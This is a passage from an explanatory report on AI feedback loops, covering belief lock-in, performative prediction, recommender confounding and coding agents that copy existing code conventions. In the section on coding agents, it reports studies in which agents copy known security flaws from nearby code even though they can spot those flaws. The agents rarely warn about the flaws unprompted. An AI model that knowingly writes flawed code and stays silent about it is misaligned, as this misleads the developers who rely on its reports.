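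Sensor networks have the same problem, but it is easier to measure there. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as "rumor propagation" or "double counting", in which data that a sensor sent out earlier comes back to it and looks new. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) applies the engineers' term "data incest" to cases where people count one person's information twice because they do not know who has been talking to whom.

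*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a minimal example with two estimates, each with a variance of 1 (variance measures uncertainty). If the estimates are independent, combining them halves the variance to 0.5. If one is a copy of the other, the variance should stay at 1. When nobody knows which is true, a method called covariance intersection keeps the variance at 1, which overstates the uncertainty if the estimates are independent. Funk and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of which sources are independent allows a lower variance.

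The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that sensors share only new information, meaning the difference between their expected and actual measurements, rather than their whole belief. A shelf of mugs arranged by an AI gives the next system only the first system's conclusion, without the new information behind it.

A learner that knows enough about the network can subtract the repeats. In an example from *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015), the last of seven nodes adds the two latest estimates and subtracts an earlier one that had reached it by several routes. Without a direct link from the earlier node, the last node couldn't remove the repeat exactly. Robot two has only the mugs to go on, with no direct link to robot one's original estimate.

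### A threshold for lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models double counting in a loop between an AI system and its users. It examines when this leads to lock-in, where a belief has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer shifts it. In the model, everyone is trying to estimate the same unknown number.

1. Each person takes a new, noisy measurement and averages it with their earlier ones. This average is their private belief.
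2. The AI collects everyone's overall belief, combines the beliefs and broadcasts the result.
3. Each person combines the broadcast with their private belief to form a new overall belief. They treat the AI as an independent source, although it has learned from them.
4. The AI collects the new overall beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

Every belief comes with a precision, the reciprocal of its variance, which expresses how confident its holder is. A trust matrix, W, records how much of another's precision each participant accepts. With two users it looks like this:

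| Who is updating | Trust in the AI | Trust in Alice | Trust in Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| Alice | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Bob | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

A value of 0 means ignoring the other party, 1 means accepting their stated precision in full, and a value above 1 means trusting them more than oneself. If p is the precision of the private beliefs and q that of the overall beliefs, then at each step:

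new q = new p + W × old q

The threshold depends on how much of one unit of the AI's confidence returns to it through the users. Each user takes up λ₂ of the unit, and the AI takes back λ₁ of what each user took up. With N participants, N − 1 are users, so the amount that returns is (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is below 1, each repeat is weaker than the last, and the overall beliefs converge on the truth. With 100 users and both trust values at 0.09, a unit returns as 0.81, then 0.66, then 0.53. If the product is exactly 1, the beliefs still converge on the truth, though Qiu and colleagues found overconfidence along the way in their numerical runs. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while private evidence accumulates at a steady rate. With both trust values at 0.11, the unit returns as 1.21, and after 50 circuits it has grown nearly 14,000-fold. Each user has taken only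 about 100 measurements by then, so new ones hardly count and the group's belief stops changing. In all 15 runs with a product of 1.1, the group settled on a false value.

As printed, the formal theorem is about the private beliefs, but its proof is about the overall beliefs. The private beliefs always approach the truth because they are averages of independent measurements. The proof shows only that the group has no chance of ending up exactly right, and a belief that stops changing very close to the truth still counts as false. How far off the group ends up depends largely on the luck of its early measurements.

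The result depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues call the condition weak because 100 users need trust values only slightly above 0.1. This assumes the AI adds up its users' confidence. If it averaged that confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1 ÷ (N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂ however many users there were. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows. For one user with a personal assistant, the condition is λ₁ × λ₂ > 1, so at least one of the two must trust the other's belief more than its own.

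The loop would also break if users discounted what the AI had learned from them, or if trust fell enough when predictions went wrong. Gradual changes in trust would not break it as long as the product stays above 1, a case to which Qiu and colleagues extend the result. They leave open how far fact-checking, or AI abilities that do not come from human opinion, would counteract the loop. The model fits questions of shared fact better than Alice's heating, since she can feel that a room is too warm without consulting anyone.

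### Evidence from simulated groups and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used GPT-4.1-Nano to play 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority that those people consulted. The authority appeared to be an expert but drew its views from the group. On all four topics, including population decline and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg run, opinions began in two camps with an overall average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

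The instructions encouraged this by telling the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words and not to call the issue complex. No fresh evidence entered at any point, which corresponds to a = 1 in the thermostat model. The simulation therefore shows that a closed loop can eliminate disagreement, but the instructions may be a large part of why the endpoints were so extreme. It could not show convergence on a falsehood, because the issues were matters of opinion.

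Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models. They removed messages that looked automated, extracted the concepts people mentioned, and arranged them in a tree with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure, lineage diversity, reflects how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree. They applied it mostly to concepts about morality, politics or religion.

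| Question | Result on the main measure |
|---|---|
| Did diversity fall over time among GPT-4 users? | Yes |
| Did it fall among GPT-3.5-turbo users? | No, it rose |
| Did the trend turn downwards when a new model version arrived? | Yes, at all three updates studied |
| Did heavy users become less diverse after updates, allowing for other factors? | Probably, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07) |

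When all concepts are included, the result in the second row changes to a fall in diversity for both models. The update results also vary with the measure. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo update, only one of the five alternative measures fell significantly, and one rose. Among heavy users, all six measures fell, but only two of the falls were significant.

The changes when chatbots were updated are the most interesting result, because most outside influences would not shift abruptly on those dates. But an update can also alter a chatbot's style or abilities, and either could change what people discuss. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred and call for randomized trials. A narrower range of topics is also only an indirect sign of what people believe, so the data are consistent with the loop but do not establish it.

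Groups of only AI systems provide stronger evidence of lock-in. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) had language models answer factual questions while seeing one another's answers. Groups converged on the truth when most members started out right, and on a confident error when most started out wrong. Increasing the group size from 6 to 24 made no difference, and a correct minority lost 71–100% of the time. Hiding the models' confidence from one another did not help either, which suggests that they were following the majority rather than compounding stated confidence, the mechanism in Qiu and colleagues' model. If so, telling the next system how unsure its predecessor was may not be enough to prevent lock-in.

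The loop doesn't require retraining either. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studied groups of identical language models that shared a growing record of recommendations, while the models and the available options stayed fixed. Earlier experiments it reviews suggest that human participants can help. When groups repeatedly revised stories, AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included humans balanced creativity and diversity better.

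### Accurate predictions, poor service

A system can't reliably catch its own errors by checking its predictions when those predictions influence the outcome. Performative prediction is prediction that changes the data the predictor is later tested or trained on. A navigation app does this when it sends so many drivers down a quiet road that the road fills up. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), uses this example throughout.

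They distinguish two goals for such a system. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average error of model θ on the data that appear once model φ is in use.

- A model is **performatively stable** if no other model has a lower error on the data that it produces: θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*)), and the answer is θ* itself.
- A model is **performatively optimal** if its error on its own data is lower than any other model's error on *its* own data: θ minimises Risk(θ, D(θ)).

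*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that retraining a stable model on the data it produces gives the same model back. Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is easier to check because it involves the data from only one model, whereas optimality requires comparing what would happen under every alternative. The paper also proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn as they go will reach stability.

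Alice's thermostat shows why this isn't very reassuring. Suppose a system predicts what temperature she will leave the thermostat at, and sets the heating to match. If it predicts 21, she leaves it at 21, so the prediction is perfect and retraining changes nothing. The same is true of every setting from 18.5 to 21.5. Choosing the optimal model doesn't help either, because all of these settings have zero error. The error measures only whether Alice behaves as predicted, not whether she is comfortable.

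Stable predictions can also be inaccurate. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, constructs a case in which the chance of an event closely follows the forecast. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% produce chances of 1%, about 50% and 99%, respectively. A forecaster that alternates between 50% and a fraction above it is stable and almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it predicts. Yet its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this case, compared with 0.01 for a forecaster that always says 0% or always says 100%.

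The better forecaster achieves its lower error by making the outcome easier to predict. That might be welcome in an economic forecast, but a household system that used the same strategy would push Alice towards whatever behaviour was easiest to predict. Prediction error leaves out what she wants, so to serve her well, the system needs a measure of success that includes it. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) makes the related point that a routing system can look optimal on the traffic it creates while doing worse by another objective, such as one its designers left out.

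Trials on a limited group can also mislead. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a model learns from a sample of people who react to its predictions and is then used across a whole population. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population defies them. For instance, drivers in a San Francisco trial might follow a routing app while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area do the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues call the misleading sample an "empirical echo chamber".

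They prove upper limits on the resulting error, and these also have a threshold at 1. The effect of repeated retraining depends on a quantity that combines how strongly the data react to the model with how strongly the model reacts to the data. When this quantity is above 1, the limit on the error grows exponentially with the number of retrainings. At 1 the limit grows steadily, and below 1 it stays bounded. A larger sample does not solve the problem if the same share of people keeps reacting.

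Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded detail had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). The upper limit on the gap between the model's error in training and its error on the wider population was about 0.30, on a scale where a coin-flip forecast scores about 0.69. Ordinary sampling error accounted for only 0.01 of this limit and the 3% who changed accounted for the rest, so even a small reaction can make the limit much looser. The limit is a worst-case guarantee, not a measured error, and the records do not show that predictions caused the changes.

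Their practical advice is to use the early and later data for different purposes. The model trained before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee, so it is the safest one to apply to new people. The later, distorted samples are still useful for estimating how strongly people respond. In Alice's home, her choices from before the first heating system would be the best evidence of what temperature she likes. The later logs would mainly show how far a system can turn the dial before she turns it back.

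## What have recommender systems shown about learning from one's own influence?

Recommender systems are the longest-running real example of AI systems that learn from behaviour they have influenced. Each new version trains on clicks that reflect both what people wanted and what an earlier version offered them, a distortion known as algorithmic confounding.

### Two viewers and two genres

Suppose that Alice and Bob each click on half of the cooking videos they see. Alice would click on 80% of gardening videos, and Bob on 10%. A new recommender has no data on either of them and happens to start with cooking. After 100 videos, the two logs are identical, with 50 clicks on cooking and none on gardening. If the recommender treats these clicks as free choices, it will infer that Alice and Bob have the same taste and keep showing both of them cooking. Every further click will seem to confirm this.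 The recommender could detect Alice's preference for gardening only by showing her a gardening video, and nothing in its data favors doing so.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a horror fan and a science fiction fan both like drama too. A recommender that starts by showing them drama may never learn how their tastes differ. In the terms of performative prediction, its feed is stable, meaning that retraining would not change it.

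### The 2017 simulations

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users to test the effects of repeatedly retraining a recommender. The users' tastes never changed, so any change in behaviour came from the recommendations. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user picked one based on how much they expected to like it and its place in the list. Under the formula used, a user would pick the first item over the tenth unless they expected to like the tenth more than six times as much.

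Chaney and colleagues simulated four common types of recommender. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item descriptions to user profiles, one used the choices of a user's friends, and one inferred hidden tastes from patterns in everyone's choices (matrix factorisation). They compared these with a recommender that ordered items at random and an ideal one that knew exactly how much each user would like each item. In one set-up, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and then ran for 50 more. In the other, they trained after ten rounds and again in each of the remaining 90.

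Chaney and colleagues measured how similar users' choices were by pairing each user with the person the recommender considered most like them. For each pair, they divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. They compared this overlap with the same pair's overlap under ideal recommendations, since people with similar tastes should overlap somewhat. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level under all four recommenders and kept rising, but users did not like what they chose correspondingly more. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to that of the person they were paired with.

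Later simulations make the rise in similarity harder to interpret. Krauth and colleagues rebuilt this simulated world and compared an ordinary recommender with an identical one that learned from responses to randomly chosen items. The second recommender made users more alike than the first did, the opposite of what would be expected if the feedback loop were causing the similarity. In another simulated world, based on real film ratings, the loop did increase similarity. Chaney and colleagues had measured excess similarity against an ideal recommender, so their result included any similarity caused by the algorithms' own simplifications. Converging choices in a population are therefore weak evidence of confounding.

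Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, ran a newer simulation based on the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users. By the end of a run, simulated users who followed recommendations more often had sometimes consumed a wider variety of things. But each user's variety fell over the course of a run, whichever recommender was in use. How often users followed recommendations mostly affected the level of variety and had little effect on its decline, so recommendations may not be the main cause of the decline. When the simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from their own most frequent past choices, which could narrow their consumption even without recommendations.

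### Why old logs favour old habits

Developers commonly score a new recommender by how many of people's recorded choices it predicts in a part of the log that they kept out of its training. Chaney and colleagues point out that this favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. A different recommender that suggested gardening to Alice would get no credit for it, because her log contains no gardening clicks.

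Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, measured this bias with 104 models. One of their datasets came from Yahoo's music service, where 5,400 users had also rated ten songs picked at random. Those ratings formed a test that the old recommender had not shaped. In one comparison, model A scored higher than model B on the usual test, by 0.270 to 0.266 on a measure of how high each ranked the songs people liked. On the random songs, B scored higher, by 0.172 to 0.169. Five of the 1,000 songs caused the reversal. They supplied 8% of the ratings in the usual test, and B did better on the other 92%.

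These margins are tiny, but such tests are meant for choosing between close competitors. Across all 104 models, the agreement between the usual ranking and the random-song ranking was 0.62, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a smaller dataset of coat shopping, the agreement was only 0.20. Participants in that study had picked the coats for the usual test themselves, so their own browsing could have caused the mismatch.

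Public datasets seldom include what the recommender showed, so Jadidinejad and colleagues also had to use the number of ratings each item received to estimate how often it had appeared. An item can have many ratings because the system promoted it or because people went looking for it. Chaney and colleagues advise operators to log details of the recommender alongside people's behaviour, which would help to distinguish these two causes.

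### What people say they want

Another check is to ask people. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. The researchers collected the top ten posts that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, then asked which posts the user wanted to see more of. Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher, a very small difference, and rated its political choices 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a log of that time would overstate how much they preferred its choices.

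Other comparisons also find a gap. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than random feeds were. Xu, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Separating and Learning Latent Confounders to Enhancing User Preferences Modeling*, examined a dataset that records both ratings and whether people really liked each item. People liked many of the items that had negative feedback. Part of that mismatch may come from counting any rating below 4 as negative.

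*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, conflicts with users' stated values, according to Stanford (2026). However, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) notes that someone may not want a feed that matches their values.

How researchers ask people what they want also affects the results. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview with them, and 29% preferred the ordinary one. When participants filled in a structured form instead, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to show a preference. Ranking posts by stated wishes can narrow a feed. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, mainly because posts from the other political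 side disappeared. The young adults' news feeds did not narrow in this way.

These gaps could have two causes. The recommender limits what people can click on, and people also click on things they would rather see less of. If Alice opens every angry post she comes across but wants to see fewer of them, her clicks will misrepresent her wishes even in a random feed. The remedy below addresses only the first cause.

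### Correcting for what people saw

A log records how people responded to the gardening videos that the recommender chose to show them, and those viewers were mostly people the recommender had already classified as gardeners. It is more useful to know how people would respond to a gardening video if something outside the loop, such as a coin toss, determined who saw it. This is called the intervention distribution, written P(R | do(A)), where A is the recommendation and R is the response. The "do" means that the recommendation does not depend on the system's estimate of the person.

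Krauth and colleagues show how to estimate this distribution from ordinary logs. The operator needs to know how likely each recommendation was, given the system's estimates at the time, and it can get these probabilities from its own software, which calculated them. It then weights each response by 1 divided by the recommendation's probability, so that responses to unlikely recommendations count for more.

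Suppose the recommender now fills each place in the feed with cooking 90% of the time and gardening 10% of the time. In a typical run of 100 videos, Alice and Bob would respond like this:

| Genre | Videos shown | Alice's clicks | Alice's weighted clicks | Bob's clicks | Bob's weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 90 | 45 | 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 | 45 | 45 ÷ 0.9 = 50 |
| Gardening | 10 | 8 | 8 ÷ 0.1 = 80 | 1 | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 |

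Alice clicked on cooking 45 times and gardening 8 times, so her raw clicks make her look like a cooking enthusiast. The weighted figures, 80 for gardening and 50 for cooking, show that she prefers gardening and that Bob does not.

The ten gardening videos lower Bob's total from 50 clicks to 46, because he clicks on one of them and would have clicked on five cooking videos in their place. Alice's total rises from 50 to 53. A real catalogue contains thousands of topics, most of which would bore any given person, so a fully random feed would be far worse. Krauth and colleagues call the loss of quality unacceptable, and Jadidinejad and colleagues call random feeds impractical, though neither paper measures the loss.

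Smaller interventions are feasible. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix showed each group more titles from one category, such as television series, in place of randomly chosen titles from outside that category. The changes were about as large as those in the company's routine experiments.

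Weighting becomes unreliable when exposure is rare. If gardening had a 1% chance of being shown, Alice would see about one gardening video in 100, and a single click would decide whether her estimated interest was 0 or 100. In the tests by Jadidinejad and colleagues, plain weighting did not match the random ratings significantly better than the usual test did. They then separated the few heavily rated items from the rest, scored each group on its own and combined the scores in proportion to the number of ratings. This raised agreement from 0.62 to 0.71 for the songs and from 0.20 to 0.28 for the coats.

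If an item had no chance of being shown, there are no clicks to weight. A method by Krauth and colleagues can fill some of these gaps. If a system never recommends the same film twice, the method reuses the user's response from the film's first appearance and assumes that their tastes have stayed the same. But the film must have had some chance of being shown at some point. If gardening never had one, reweighting Alice's cooking clicks can't reveal her interest in it.

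Their evidence comes from simulations. In one with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction cut the average squared prediction error from 2.00 to 1.82. In others, the corrected recommender did better than the uncorrected one, but a model that learned from randomly chosen items usually did better than both.

### What happened on real platforms

One large experiment suggests that a recommender can miss an interest because it has shown users too little of the relevant content. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video platform in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users. Each user received at most one boosted clip, in a feed of around 400 videos a day.

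Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the treated users' feeds was about 4% larger than in the other group's, and the share of videos about books was about 2% smaller. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. The logs were "self-censoring" because people who rarely saw such videos had little chance to respond to them. When people responded to the boosted clip, the recommender updated on those responses.

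This would favor small doses of exposure, but the explanation is uncertain. The clips may have acted as advertisements and created new demand. Luo and colleagues reply that the recommender changed what it offered across many categories, but new demand might have caused the same change. The effect is also surprisingly large, since it implies that people who saw a clip because of the boost used the app 93% more at night that week. More viewing also does not show that the recommendations match people's wishes better, especially when people stay up late after a reminder to sleep.

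Other experiments have looked for effects on users' opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users in the United States to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. Science Media Centre Spain reports in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that nearly 5,000 users took part and that switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

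Earlier studies that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram also found no political effects. Milli and colleagues cite one that looked for changes in hostility between political camps for up to three months. They also cite research finding that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests that these viewers were looking for such channels. Findings from field studies of variety also conflict. In the review by Barlacchi and colleagues, some studies find that recommendations broaden what individuals consume, and others find that they narrow it.

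These null results are good evidence against large, quick effects on political attitudes, but weak evidence on whether recommendations match what people want to watch. A recommender can get that wrong without changing anyone's politics. Switching off an algorithm also may not remove its influence. Milli and colleagues note that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm shows them, so over time it also shapes their chronological feed. The list of accounts a user follows is then partly AI-originated state, even though the user pressed every "follow" button. None of these field experiments tested whether successive versions of a recommender moved further from what users said they wanted, so the compounding seen in simulations has not been measured on real platforms.

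### From feeds to cupboards

The bias in testing also applies to household robots. If developers judge a new tidying robot by how well it predicts where things are in kitchens that an older robot tidied, a robot with the older one's habits will score best. The problem of missing exposure applies too. If the old robot always put mugs on the right, Alice never had a chance to react to mugs on the left.

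The correction is harder to transfer because it depends on a log. A recommender's operator usually records what it showed and can work out how likely each item was to appear. A cupboard has no such record, and a new robot from another maker would not have the old robot's history or the probabilities behind its choices. Codebases and shared folders may have a history of changes, but it does not include the alternatives an agent considered or how likely it was to choose each one.

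Experiments in a kitchen also yield less data and cause more inconvenience. A video platform can try hundreds of items a day on each user and pool what it learns across millions of people, and a viewer can swipe past a bad recommendation. Moving Alice's mugs to the left for a month would yield one observation about one household, and she would spend part of the month opening the wrong door. Her reaction would also be harder to interpret, because she can leave a mug where it is without thinking about it. On the short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied, each video fills the screen, so the viewer has to consider it at least briefly.

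## Do coding agents treat earlier machine-written code as what people want?

AI systems both read and rearrange codebases, as they do Alice's kitchen, but researchers can copy a codebase exactly. They can give an agent the same task in two versions of a project that differ in a single coding habit, then see whether the agent's new code differs too. Software therefore offers the best controlled evidence on whether agents follow what earlier systems left behind.

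At some companies, AI already writes most of the new code. Anthropic states in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) that Anthropic has since told US regulators the figure passed 90% in September. Google's share was 75% in April, up from 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

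Both companies build AI, so their figures are probably higher than most. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on the code-hosting platform GitHub began with an agent's draft in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Nobody has measured the share across the whole industry.

### Six choices with no wrong answer

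Suppose Alice has an app for tracking tasks, and she asks an agent to add a feature for looking up a single task. The agent must decide whether the app should return the task's ID as a number or as text. Both work, and Alice has not said which she wants. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu and colleagues built an app like this to find out what determines how agents make such choices.

They chose six pairs of equally correct options. Besides the ID format, these covered how to name fields, how to name true-or-false values, whether to put a wrapper around response data, how to report errors, and whether to convert priority codes into labels with a lookup table or a chain of "if" statements. Hidden tests accepted either option. The four agents were two Claude models and two OpenAI models, each running in its maker's coding software. The full study had 5,625 trials.

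The app had six endpoints, pieces of code that each answer one kind of request. Three handled tasks and three handled projects. The agent had to add another endpoint for tasks. When Zhu and colleagues removed all six, the agents had the same default for each pair of options and chose it in 359 of 360 trials. When all six endpoints used the opposite option, the agents matched the existing code instead, again in 359 of 360 trials.

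Zhu and colleagues also split the existing code between the two options. For each pair, the table shows how often new code used the option labelled the alternative.

| Existing files that used the alternative | New code that used it |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One of the three task files | 21% |
| Two of the three task files | 49% |
| All three task files, no project files | 96% |
| All three project files, no task files | 4% |

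In all of these trials with existing code, the instructions told the agents to follow its conventions, though without naming the choice under test. The result of 359 out of 360 therefore partly measures obedience to that instruction. Zhu and colleagues point out that real projects often give contributors the same advice, which makes the result realistic. But the trials do not show how much agents would defer to existing code without being told to.

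Unlike robot two, which counted mugs, the agents did not simply count examples. In one test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a single example in the file that lists tasks led to 11 adoptions in 15 trials, while two examples in the other task files led to none. When Sonnet's project files used text IDs and its task files used numbers, it followed the task files, even though the project files were in view in all 45 trials and it explicitly discussed the conflict in 22 of them.

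This looks more like matching the nearest code than inferring what the team prefers, since a general preference would presumably show in the team's project files too. But every version of the app with project files also had task files, so the agents never had to decide whether to carry a pattern from one part of the app into a part with no established pattern. That would have been a better test of whether they had inferred a preference.

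### When the habit began as an agent's default

The agents' shared defaults make it hard to learn what Alice wants from code they wrote. With no existing endpoints to copy, the agents used numbers in all 60 trials on the ID question. If an agent wrote Alice's first task file without instructions about IDs, it would have used numbers whatever she wanted, so the numbers aren't evidence of her wishes. A text ID would be more informative, because none of the agents chose text unprompted. It would suggest that a person asked for text or that the agent copied older code.

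Later agents would then match the first file. After ten more features, Alice's app would have eleven files with numeric IDs, and a newcomer would see a firm convention. As with the eleven mugs, the later files add no evidence beyond the first, and here the first file gave no evidence of what Alice wants.

Where the existing code was mixed, new code used the agents' defaults more often than the existing code did. In the five pairs where the alternative was not the agents' default, 16% of new code used it when one task file in three did, and 44% when two in three did. In the remaining pair, where the alternative was the default, the figures were 45% and 72%. These percentages come from adding up the counts that Zhu and colleagues give for each pair. If this continued as a project grew, the agents' defaults would gradually displace other choices, including any that a person had made on purpose.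 That is an extrapolation, because each trial added only one feature and the position of an example mattered as well as the number of examples.

### A sentence from Alice

Existing code had far less influence once someone stated a preference. Zhu and colleagues made all six endpoints use the alternative to the option they wanted, then tried different ways of asking for the option they wanted. They ran these tests with two agents and two of the pairs.

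| Guidance in the task description | Trials that worked and used the requested option |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

The written rule named the option and gave it precedence over the existing code. The rule worked just as well in the project's instruction file, which the agent's software loads automatically. Examples alone worked every time with one agent, GPT-6 Sol, but Sonnet ignored all 15 examples that showed text IDs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an example acts as one more precedent alongside those already in the code, whereas a rule specifies which precedent the agent should follow.

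The main results also held in four open-source projects in three programming languages. Agents matched the nearby code in all 945 error-handling trials that could be scored and in 85% of those on the response wrapper. In one project, however, Sonnet left out the wrapper in all 30 trials where the nearby code used it. A written rule raised the success rate for the wrapper from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

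A mistaken convention in code is therefore much easier to correct than robot two's belief about mugs, which persisted even after Alice made ten moves that contradicted it. A one-sentence instruction from Alice can outweigh every existing file. But she has to know that there is a choice to make, and if the app works, she has little reason to inspect its ID format.

### Copying flaws

If Alice has no view about IDs, an agent that matches the existing code does her no harm, but she would certainly object to a security hole. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents copy security holes too.

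In Sun and colleagues' first setting, an agent had to build a web application in a project that already contained up to five others. The new application did not depend on these neighbours, so the agent could have ignored them. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of every neighbour and used them in 96 tasks. Across three agents, insecure neighbours lowered the share of working, secure applications by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours, while secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points.

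The second setting used 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues removed code from a place where the project once had a known memory flaw and asked the agent to write it again. Similar code elsewhere in the project was safe in one task of each pair and unsafe in the other. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol read a neighbouring file and included a safety check only when that file had one. Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

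The averages of 3.4 and 35.4 points have different baselines, since the smaller one compares insecure neighbours with none at all. The gap between secure and insecure neighbours in the web tasks was 7.8 points, still much smaller than the effect in the C and C++ projects, where an agent had to consult the surrounding code to do the job. Insecure neighbours had little consistent effect when their type of flaw could not occur in the new application, even when the instructions told agents to follow the existing style. This suggests agents were copying particular patterns and not just lowering their standards.

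This study also helps with the main weakness of the evidence from Zhu and colleagues, because agents in the comparisons behind the figures of 3.4, 7.8 and 35.4 points copied existing code without being told to follow existing conventions. Adding that instruction increased the gaps in the C and C++ tasks from 25–49 points to 39–55. Warning agents not to introduce bugs, or reminding them to write secure code, reduced them to 11–32 points.

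In the web tasks, the warning about bugs reduced both the benefit of secure neighbouring code and the harm from insecure neighbouring code. Agents seem to have copied less of both, not copied more selectively. So general caution was less effective than the specific rule Zhu and colleagues used, though someone has to spot a problem before they can write a specific rule for it.

### What the agents knew

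Sun and colleagues then questioned three of the agents about their flawed C and C++ solutions. When asked to check the code for bugs, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases they cited similar, equally flawed code elsewhere in the project. Across all five agents, between zero and 11.8% of each agent's flawed solutions had come with an unprompted warning.

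An agent's later explanation of its choice may not describe the actual cause, but here it matches the result of the controlled comparison, in which only the similar code changed. The agents often knew how to avoid the flaw but followed the existing code anyway.

It is harder to say whether the agents took that code for what people want. No sensible developer wants an exploitable hole, but an agent can copy one without forming any belief about the developer's wishes. It may be matching a pattern, or it may assume that the earlier author had a good reason. Neither study measured what the agents believed about the developer's wishes, so neither can establish misattribution. Either way, the next agent to read the code finds the unwanted pattern in two places instead of one.

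In the web tasks, the neighbouring code was machine-written. Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write many candidates, then kept the ones that worked best, breaking ties in favour of those with more security failures. They edited these with the help of another Claude model to make the secure and insecure versions. So later agents did pick up flaws from earlier models' code, but the researchers had selected and arranged those flaws.

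### The case for following precedent anyway

Following existing code is usually right, whoever wrote it. If half of Alice's app returns IDs as numbers and half as text, every program that uses the app has to handle both. Consistent code is also easier to read. A new contributor, human or machine, may not know why an earlier choice was necessary. Copying sound code also helps security, as the secure neighbours showed.

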